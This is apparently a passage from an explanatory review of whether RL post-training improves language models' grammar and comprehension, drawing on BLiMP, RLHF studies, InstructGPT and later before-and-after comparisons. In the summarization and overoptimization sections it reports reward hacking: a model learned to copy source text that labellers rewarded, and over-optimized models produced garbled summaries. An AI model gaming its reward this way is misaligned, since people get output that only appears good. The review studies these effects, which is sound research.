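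Suppose that after "The dogs in my bedroom", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.3 and "is" a probability of 0.1, and that it predicts the rest of the sentence equally well either way. The sentence with "are" is then three times as probable, so the model would pass a BLiMP item comparing the two. The test suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions. But a model that passes can still make grammatical errors when it writes. If this model chose between the two verbs in proportion to their probabilities, it would write "is" one time in four. Later training could make such errors rarer without changing the BLiMP score.

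The table combines the original results with scores for other models from *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026).

| Model or judge | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, retrained | 100 million tokens | 74.8% |
| Small GPT-2, retrained | 10 billion tokens | 80.1% |
| GPT-2, original test | 8 million web pages | 81.5% |
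| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | Over 15 trillion tokens | 84.2% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% |
| Majority vote of people | | 96.4% |

A small model learned most of what BLiMP measures from 100 million tokens, and far larger models trained on far more data scored less than ten points higher. The remaining errors are concentrated in a few areas. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras, 2026) trained models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters by plain next-token prediction. The models scored above 93% on agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books", not "this books"), but only 60% to 63% on "islands", phrases that a question word can't be moved out of. English speakers accept "What did Anna say that Tom broke?" but not "What did Anna leave after Tom broke?"

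Some of the shortfall may come from the benchmark. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that many are implausible in meaning and too similar in structure. These flaws can't be the whole explanation, because better training data raises the low scores.

### Repairing weak grammar with more examples

Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP sets on which it scored below 50%. For each set, they trained a new model the same way, except that they replaced 1% of the text with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 examples of the relevant construction. Scores rose on eight of the nine sets.

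The largest gain was on a set about the reach of "only". English speakers accept "Only the students that Jane knows have ever failed", but not "The students that only Jane knows have ever failed", because "ever" needs "only" to apply to the whole statement. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. Another set contrasts sentences like "It is herself that Anna admires" with unacceptable ones like "It is herself that admires Anna". Accuracy on that set rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and about 30 examples brought it to 72.3%. Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters scored 49.6% on the same set. Adding the same amount of unrelated synthetic text brought no comparable gains.

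Only four of the eight sets that improved were clear successes. Two stayed below 50%, and two others ended at about 52%, too close to chance to count as learned. The ninth set fell from 49.0% to 46.0%. It tests sentences like "The actresses who met Alice blamed themselves", where a model may wrongly match the pronoun to the nearer name. Renduchintala and Bhatia also tried the method on only one small model. Still, the four successes show that prediction can teach constructions that models usually get wrong, if the training text contains them. Another language model wrote the synthetic documents, but the small model learned from them by next-token prediction, with no rewards.

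Yamaguchi and colleagues got a broader but smaller improvement, again without a reward, by turning ordinary text into exercises such as correcting typos and restoring the order of shuffled sentences. Mixing these exercises into pretraining raised overall BLiMP scores by 1.6 to 2.8 points and scores on island effects by about 7 to 11 points. Together, these studies weaken any argument that poor grammar scores show a need for RL, since better data is a simpler remedy.

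### Does using language take something more?

Mahowald and colleagues argue that prediction is enough for formal competence, but not always for functional competence. Their main evidence is that the two improved differently as models grew. Models of about GPT-2's size already had good grammar, and later models levelled off near human performance in English. Reasoning and world knowledge improved less consistently with scale, and developers turned to other methods, including RLHF and connecting models to external tools.

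GPT-3's results fit this pattern. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, though it could write fluently about both. Mahowald and colleagues also accept that prediction teaches some functional skills, because people write down so much of what they know and how they reason, but they leave open how far this can go.

But supervised training can also provide the "something more". On the harder, high-school part of RACE, GPT-3 scored 46.8% with examples in the prompt. GPT-1, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, had scored 57.4% after fine-tuning, most likely because it had been trained on labelled exam questions. This large improvement in a functional skill involved no RL.

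The argument would be simpler if models had separate mechanisms for form and function, as the human brain seems to. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this division in five models, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they found a "circuit", a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. To check a circuit for verb agreement, for example, they might give the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still predicts "are", the circuit is enough for the task.

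Hanna and colleagues found no single language network. Formal circuits shared few parts with functional circuits, but they also shared few with one another. Still, a circuit for one formal task worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which suggests a partial separation between the two kinds. The claim that prediction teaches grammar is unaffected, because it depends on what models can do rather than which circuits they use. But we can't assume from these results that training aimed at reasoning will leave grammar untouched. Testing the same models before and after post-training is a better way to find out.

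### How base models failed as products

Despite this ability, base models were awkward to use. A base model might respond to a question with more questions, because one question follows another on many web pages, such as quizzes and exam papers. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 often treated the first sentence of a news story as a tweet, then wrote replies to it. Such continuations are not failures of language, since they can be grammatical and suit the kind of page the model has inferred, but they are not what the user wanted.

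The same problem can make a model's understanding look worse than it is. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 at first got 52.7% right. Most of its wrong answers were reasonable next words that didn't end the sentence. When Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, which rarely end a passage, its score rose to 63.2% with no further training.

Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself or became incoherent in longer passages. In the news article that readers found easiest to identify as machine-written, a television presenter says "you can change your mind" three times in a row. These failures count against prediction alone because writing a coherent page is a basic part of using language, even though each sentence is grammatical and Mahowald and colleagues would class keeping track of a story as functional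 competence.

These problems have more than one cause. Some repetition comes from how developers pick words from the model's probabilities. When generating summaries, Radford and colleagues sampled from the two most likely words at each step, partly because always taking the most likely word produced more repetition. Exposure bias could also contribute, since an odd sentence becomes part of the text the model continues from.

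Rewards could plausibly help here, because they can penalize a passage that repeats or contradicts itself. Brown and colleagues note that next-token training gives every token equal weight, regardless of how much it matters to the reader. They expected prediction alone to reach its limits eventually, and suggested learning the training objective from people and fine-tuning with RL.

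## 2019 to 2022: learning from human preferences

In 2019, a year before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers began training language models on human judgments instead of scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. They first used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to change the style of GPT-2's text. In the third of three studies, they used it to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

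### How RLHF works

The method has four steps.

1. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune a pretrained model on them. This is SFT.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to each of many prompts. Paid workers, called labellers, choose the best response or rank them all.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It starts as a copy of a language model, but with a new output layer that gives one score for a whole response.
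4. The fine-tuned model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model near its SFT version.

For the last step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the model. Lambert describes InstructGPT's version of the whole procedure as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023.

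For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The reward model's loss on this comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers $y_w$.

Suppose someone posts that their landlord has ignored a broken fridge for a month. Summary A mentions the landlord and the delay, while summary B is just "My fridge broke." The labeller prefers A, but the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores reach 1.5 and 0.3, the predicted probability is 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26.

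A ranking of four responses gives six such pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which choices are random but better options win more often. If labellers also have systematic biases, the reward model can learn the wrong preferences.

During RL, the KL penalty adjusts each response's score. If RL has made a response 1,000 times as likely as it was after SFT, the logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty lowers its score by 0.14.

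### Happier stories and copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first used RL to change writing style. They adapted a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to fiction by next-token prediction on books, then had labellers read a passage with four short continuations and choose the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive". After RL based on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the new continuations to those from the model before RL 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. In the RL-trained model's continuation of a scene at a police station, the constable waved the visitors in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

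Training a model to write happier text took only a small shift at each word. Ziegler and colleagues held the model's KL divergence from the original at about 10 nats over 24 tokens, so a typical token in its continuations was only about 1.5 times as likely as under the original model. The fluent English came from pretraining, since labellers judged style alone and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

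The researchers collected 60,000 human choices between summaries and compared RL with SFT on human-written summaries. They checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy themselves.

| Training after pretraining | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then RL | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RL alone | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

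The model trained with RL alone mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% when RL followed SFT. Labellers preferred the RL-only model's summaries to the SFT model's 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. But copied sentences are nearly always accurate and grammatical, because a person wrote them, so these preferences are weak evidence of how well the model itself writes. When the model had first learned to paraphrase through SFT, adding RL barely improved accuracy.

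Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was a safe way to earn reward. They also suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick. This would explain why labellers preferred the RL-only summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the RL-only summaries.

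### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used larger models built like GPT-3. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large.

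The researchers then tested the models on news articles, which none of them had been trained to summarize. Labellers rated the overall quality of the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with example summaries in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| SFT, then RL | 4.86 | 5.25 |

SFT made little difference, and RL added 0.60 points to the smaller model and 0.84 to the larger. Part of the gain came from length. The larger RLHF model's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for the SFT model's. Based on how ratings rose with length for these two models, the extra 48 characters account for roughly 0.2 to 0.4 of the 0.84 points. For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of the gap to length.

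RL also had better information in this comparison. The SFT model imitated whatever Reddit users had written, including poor summaries, while RL used thousands of hours of careful judgments. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required similar effort to write good examples for SFT, which they couldn't afford.

They also tried best-of-N, which doesn't train the language model any further. The SFT model writes N summaries, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, labellers found these summaries about as good as those from RL. The SFT model wrote all of them, so at those reward levels RL's better summaries did not require a writing ability that the SFT model lacked.

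Labellers also scored each summary for coverage of the important points, accuracy, and coherence (whether it was easy to understand and free of English errors). RLHF models scored higher than SFT models on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. All the models, including those with only pretraining, scored high on coherence.

In one Reddit post, a user had forgotten to give a boss their schedule from a second job, so they got no shifts that week. The pretrained model's summary was "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." It scored a perfect 7 for coherence but 3 for coverage. The RLHF model's summary explained the forgotten schedule and scored 6 for both. RL made the summary more informative, but the pretrained model's English was already correct.

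### What happens when RL goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized some models against an earlier reward model by weakening the KL penalty. As the reward rose, people liked the summaries more at first, then less.

One of these models had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 to 18 for the final RLHF models. When a 28-year-old wrote about wanting to learn gymnastics, the model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Other summaries also described people as acting "stubbornly", and many ended with pleas for help in misspelled English. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies of how RL affects grammar. The SFT model had written normal English, and using RL to raise its score made its grammar much worse.

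*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the problem more systematically, using a second reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization occurred with both RL and best-of-N. With RL, the second model's score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then declines, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the finding. Doubling the initial improvement therefore takes about four times the divergence. The same rise and fall appears in later methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

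### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and to a much wider range of requests. About 40 labellers wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked outputs for another set of 33,000. RL then used 31,000 prompts with no human answers or rankings. Training the largest of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

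The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Alternative | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples of instruction following in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on either of two collections of standard language tasks | 78% and 79% |

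Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-3 noticeably more competitive without any training, so part of its problem was failing to identify what users wanted. The 71% and 73% figures are too close to show whether prompting or SFT worked better, but Ouyang and colleagues' wider comparisons put SFT ahead. RL then clearly improved on SFT, though, as with the summaries, it also used additional human judgments.

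When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 replied in fluent French, but it continued the prompt as if it were part of a list of writing exercises, adding three more story prompts. When asked about a piece of computer code, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, but sometimes produced a list of multiple-choice options instead. In both cases, InstructGPT's advantage was that it did what the user asked.

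Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But the smaller model did far worse on standard tests, scoring 56% at choosing a plausible ending for a passage, against GPT-3's 79%, and 28 BLEU at translating French into English, against 40. People can therefore prefer a model's answers even when its language skills are worse.

### Losses on standard language tests

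Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on existing benchmarks. These scores are for the largest models, with examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD, F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Passage questions that need counting or comparing (DROP, F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
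| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Whether a passage implies a statement (RTE, %) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA, %) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The table separates the effects of SFT and RL only approximately, because RL did not start from the SFT model shown. That model was trained for 16 passes through the example answers, while RL started from a version trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

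RL lowered scores on three of these tests, most of all on translation and questions about a passage. To reverse these drops, Ouyang and colleagues added next-token prediction to the RL stage, with eight pretraining passages for every response the model wrote, and called this version InstructGPT. It recovered fully on SQuAD and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still scored lower on DROP and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't work as well. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the scores. Paulus and colleagues had also needed continued next-token training to keep their summaries readable.

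Some of the lost points may not reflect worse understanding. F1 counts overlapping words, so if the reference answer is "25 to 44", the correct answer "People aged 25 to 44 were second" earns only 60 out of 100. A model that had learned to answer in full sentences would therefore lose points. HellaSwag avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of four given endings. Scores on it dropped after SFT and did not drop further after RL. Without human grading of the same answers, we can't tell from the scores how much RL reduced comprehension.

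RTE, the implication test, is where RL may most plausibly have improved comprehension. Without examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 57.0% and the RL model 70.4%. But the SFT model reached 70.0% with examples, so RL seems to have made an existing ability easier to use. This evidence is weak because the test has only 277 questions and the smaller models' results are erratic.

RL's largest gain was in truthfulness. SFT raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 28% to 52%, but only 27% of all answers were both true and informative. RL raised that figure to 75%. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the text provided. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT.

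### What the labellers rewarded

When labellers ranked InstructGPT's training outputs, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and avoiding harm. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first. The evaluation instructions defined helpful responses as ones that used clear language, answered the question the user meant to ask, and didn't ramble. Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers that being understandable mattered more than correct grammar.

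The way labellers judged answers could also produce new faults. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge partly because they had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty.

A reward model learns only from differences between the responses that labellers compare. If two responses are both grammatical, the choice between them contains no information about grammar. It can still contain information about which one is more relevant, more truthful or better at following the instruction, and RLHF brought clear gains in these areas.

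The reward models show that a good deal of comprehension was present before RL. Stiennon and colleagues edited summaries to swap people's roles, so that the person who did something became the person it happened to. Their larger reward model, which was trained with pretraining, SFT and labelled comparisons but no RL, scored the original summary higher 97% of the time.

None of the three studies measured grammar directly, for instance with minimal pairs. Their main evidence that RL added little to grammar is that labellers gave high coherence scores to summaries from models with no post-training.

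## 2023 to 2026: the same models tested before and after post-training

InstructGPT's scores did not show whether post-training had changed what the model understood or only how it answered. Since 2023, several groups have run the same tests on base models and their post-trained versions. Most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and RL, but they still give a rough limit on what RL adds. If the two versions score alike, RL can have improved the tested skill only if SFT had damaged it by a similar amount.

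### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The exams included university admission tests, sommelier qualifications and AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The prompts contained worked examples, so the base model could answer by continuing a pattern, without needing to follow instructions.

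Scores on individual exams moved much more than the average. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell, and the typical change was about 5.5 points.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| SAT reading | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| GRE verbal | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| AP English Language | 55.6% | 51.1% |
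| AP English Literature | 63.6% | 69.1% |

SAT writing, which asks candidates to correct and improve short texts, is the closest to a grammar test. Its score fell by nearly 7 points, but the section has only 44 questions, and the base model got 40 right while the RLHF model got 37. The chemistry gain was seven questions out of 60. The model also wrote an explanation before each answer, sampled with some randomness, so a second run could have changed several answers. The last five exams in the table all test reading or written English, and their average score fell from 78.0% to 76.9%.

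OpenAI did not make this comparison for questions that require a written answer, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The exam results are therefore good evidence about reading and knowledge, but almost no evidence about whether RLHF improved GPT-4's essays.

### Truthfulness and calibration

Post-training changed GPT-4 much more on two other measures. One is TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with familiar falsehoods among the wrong options. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the wrong options include the proverb that you can't. OpenAI reports that the base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 and that RLHF improved the score greatly. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. Even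 if the gain is real, it need not involve better comprehension. People write the proverb far more often than they deny it, so a model that predicts text well can favour it even if it has processed the question correctly.

The other measure, calibration, got worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8, it should be right about 80% of the time. OpenAI checked this on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy closely, but the post-trained model's did not.

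OpenAI doesn't identify the cause, but the KL-penalised objective could have this effect. Suppose that on a set of two-option questions, the model's top answer is right 70% of the time, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.70. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the top answer gets 0.7 on average and the alternative 0.3. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the top answer by $\exp(0.4/0.2) \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to about 0.95, though that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Next-token training would penalise this overconfidence, because its loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies.

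This matters for testing language, because the standard grammar tests read a model's knowledge from its probabilities.

### Three ways to test the same grammar

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 sets of BLiMP sentence pairs with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words turn up roughly 2 to 16 times in 100 million words of English. One rare pair contrasts "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" with the same sentence containing "this dealerships". They scored each model with three readouts:

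1. **Sentence probability.** The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. This is the usual BLiMP measure.
2. **Framed probability.** The comparison is the same, but each sentence follows a statement that the next sentence is grammatically acceptable.
3. **Direct question.** The prompt asks whether a sentence is acceptable, and the researchers compare the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The model passes if "Yes" is more likely for the grammatical sentence, even if it leans towards "Yes" for both.

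The table gives accuracy averaged over the three levels of word frequency. The tuned versions are the developers' own chat models, with all post-training completed.

| Model | Sentence probability | Framed probability | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
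| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

Post-training seems to have badly damaged Gemma's grammar on the first readout but improved it on the third. In White and Arase's figures, Llama's accuracy measured by sentence probability rose by about a point after tuning, although they write that tuning consistently lowers it. Qwen's fell by only 1.4 points, so Gemma is the only one of the three models with a large loss.

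A model can't reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without some information about the difference. A high score by any method is therefore evidence of knowledge, while a low score may only mean that the method failed to detect it. The tuned Gemma scores 88.3% when asked directly, so it can't have forgotten most of its grammar. A much smaller base model, Gemma 4 E4B, shows the opposite pattern, scoring 77.3% by sentence probability but only 52.9%, close to guessing, when asked directly.

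White and Arase suggest that after post-training, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects preferences about dialogue and format. A general fall in probability would not be enough to cause Gemma's errors, because it would affect both sentences in a pair. Very rare words made sentences far less probable but lowered the base models' accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. Gemma's probabilities must have shifted unevenly. For example, if the grammatical sentence was three times as probable as the ungrammatical one, and tuning made a phrase in the grammatical sentence five times less likely for reasons of style, the model would now fail the pair.

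The gains on the direct question need the same caution, because tuning also gives a model practice at answering questions. Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) put an explanation of the relevant grammar rule in the prompt before asking for a judgment. On BLiMP sentences with words like "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 98.7% without further training. Some of that gain came from being given the rule rather than from better access to what the model already knew, but the model still had to apply the rule to each sentence. Gains were modest on island effects, which are also a weak point for base models.

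The rare words also help test whether tuning taught new grammar. Some pairs depend on facts about a particular verb. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable, but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" doesn't take an object. If post-training had taught such facts, it should have narrowed the gap between common and very rare words. On the direct question, that gap stayed at 4.5 points for Llama and shrank only from 1.6 to 1.4 points for Gemma and from 1.6 to 1.2 for Qwen. Tuning raised scores for familiar and unfamiliar words by about the same amount, as one would expect if it mainly made the models better at answering this type of question.

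Smaller models may not get even that benefit. After tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score fell from 77.9% to 73.9% when measured by sentence probability, and from 81.7% to 78.7% when measured by direct question.

### Minimal pairs in Quebec French

*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) used sentence probability to test 77 open models on 1,761 minimal pairs from an official Quebec language guide. Twelve native speakers also judged the pairs. The paper concludes that instruction tuning gives no decisive advantage and sometimes hurts performance.

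Beauchemin and colleagues' main example of harm is Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary negation. Their text reports a fall from 96.49% to 85.09%, but their results table shows 94.74% and 89.47%, a difference of six pairs out of 114. Averaged over all 20 kinds of pair in the table, the base model scored 88.6% and the tuned model 88.0%. Scores fell on ten kinds and rose on eight. They suggest that tuning may have overwritten some grammar, or that tuning mostly in English may have hurt the model's French, but the overall change is so small that there is little to explain.

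Post-training didn't fix the base model's weaknesses either. On pairs that depend on word meaning, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 70.8%, while people scored 81.4%. Other pairs test prepositions left without an object, as in the English "the girl I went out with", a construction that French mostly disallows. On these, the base model scored 49.2%, the tuned model 41.3% and people 84.1%.

### Matching human readers

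Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers measure unexpectedness as surprisal, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that a model gives the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5. If a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisals should improve predictions of reading times beyond what word length and frequency explain.

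Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, measured this improvement for 26 models on two collections of reading times. Comparisons between base and tuned models gave mixed results. Judged by surprisal, the tuned Falcon models matched readers better than their base versions in every comparison, while both GPT-3.5 models did worse than GPT-3. The tuned Llama 2 models did worse than their base versions at two of three sizes on one collection and better at all three on the other.

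The pattern is clearer after accounting for how well each model predicts text. Among base models, the better predictors match human readers worse, apparently because they predict words that surprise people. Most tuned models predict ordinary text less well than their base versions, so by this trend they should match readers better. On one collection of text, for example, tuning the smallest Llama 2 raised its uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 76 words to choosing among 153. But 32 of 34 results for tuned models, across several measures of expectation, showed a worse match to readers than the base-model trend predicts.

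Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect RLHF in particular, since the Falcon models had only SFT. Their own results weaken this explanation, because a GPT-3.5 model trained by SFT without RLHF also matched readers less well than GPT-3. Further training does not always reduce the match. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned models on sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". The models then predicted reading times better, both for new sentences of this kind and for ordinary stories, even though they had become worse at predicting text.

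More recent work has found a similar loss outside reading. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models fit human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and that the gap has widened over generations of Qwen. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, base models beat their post-trained counterparts at predicting people's choices by nearly ten to one. In one-shot textbook games, where people's choices more often match theory, the post-trained models predicted better.

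*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that preference training can make a model less human-like even when people wrote all the responses and made all the choices. Suppose 70% of people answer an invitation with "ok" and 30% with a full sentence, but most judges prefer the full sentence. Training on those judgments makes the full sentence the model's usual reply, so it no longer answers as most people do, although it can still produce both replies.

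These results show that the base model's probabilities match how people use language more closely than the post-trained model's do, and that post-training shifts the probabilities partly toward a preferred way of responding. The weaker match doesn't show a loss of language ability, since people misread sentences and guess the next word poorly.

### Open models with a checkpoint for each stage

To separate the effects of SFT from those of RL, researchers need a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from after each stage of training. Few companies release these, but the Allen Institute for AI does. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then with direct preference optimization (DPO) on preference pairs, and then with RLVR.

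DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It aims at the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but it needs no separate reward model, and the model generates no new responses during training. It is a form of preference training but not RL in the strict sense.

The table shows scores for two model sizes at each stage of training. DROP is the reading test that often requires counting or comparing. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. The base scores come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), where the test settings may differ slightly.

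| Test and model size | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP), 8 billion | 59.5 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Reading (DROP), 70 billion | 78.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA, 8 billion | | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 70 billion | | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2), 8 billion | | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2), 70 billion | | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
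| School mathematics (GSM8K), 8 billion | | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |

During RL, reading comprehension scores rose by only 0.1 points in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. Over all of post-training, the smaller model gained about 3 points and the larger lost 4, most of them during DPO. SFT did little harm to these scores, although in a later experiment that used rewards during pretraining, SFT lowered general scores and RL did not. The large gains in truthfulness and chat came during DPO, so a reader comparing only the base and final models could easily have credited them to RL.

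However, this is a narrow test of RL, because Lambert and colleagues gave rewards only for correct mathematics and for following instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The flat reading scores show that this training neither helped nor harmed comprehension as a side effect. Rewards aimed at reading itself might still improve comprehension.

Differences of a few points may also come from how the models format their answers. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their tables to models that ignored the required format or repeated themselves. After post-training by its developers, Qwen2.5 72B scored only 34.2 on DROP, though it did well on most other tests.

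Base models can also fail a comprehension test because of how they answer. Ettinger and colleagues tested them on CoQA, a set of questions about passages that had been used to test GPT-2 and GPT-3, once with free answers and once with options to choose from. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 with free answers and 95.8 with options. It could not have reached the second score without understanding the passages, so nearly all its failures with free answers must come from how it answered. If someone had tested it only with free answers before and after post-training, the improvement could have looked like a huge gain in comprehension.

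On SQuAD, a simpler reading test, base models now leave little room for improvement. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 89.2 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 93.5, compared with about 70 for GPT-3.

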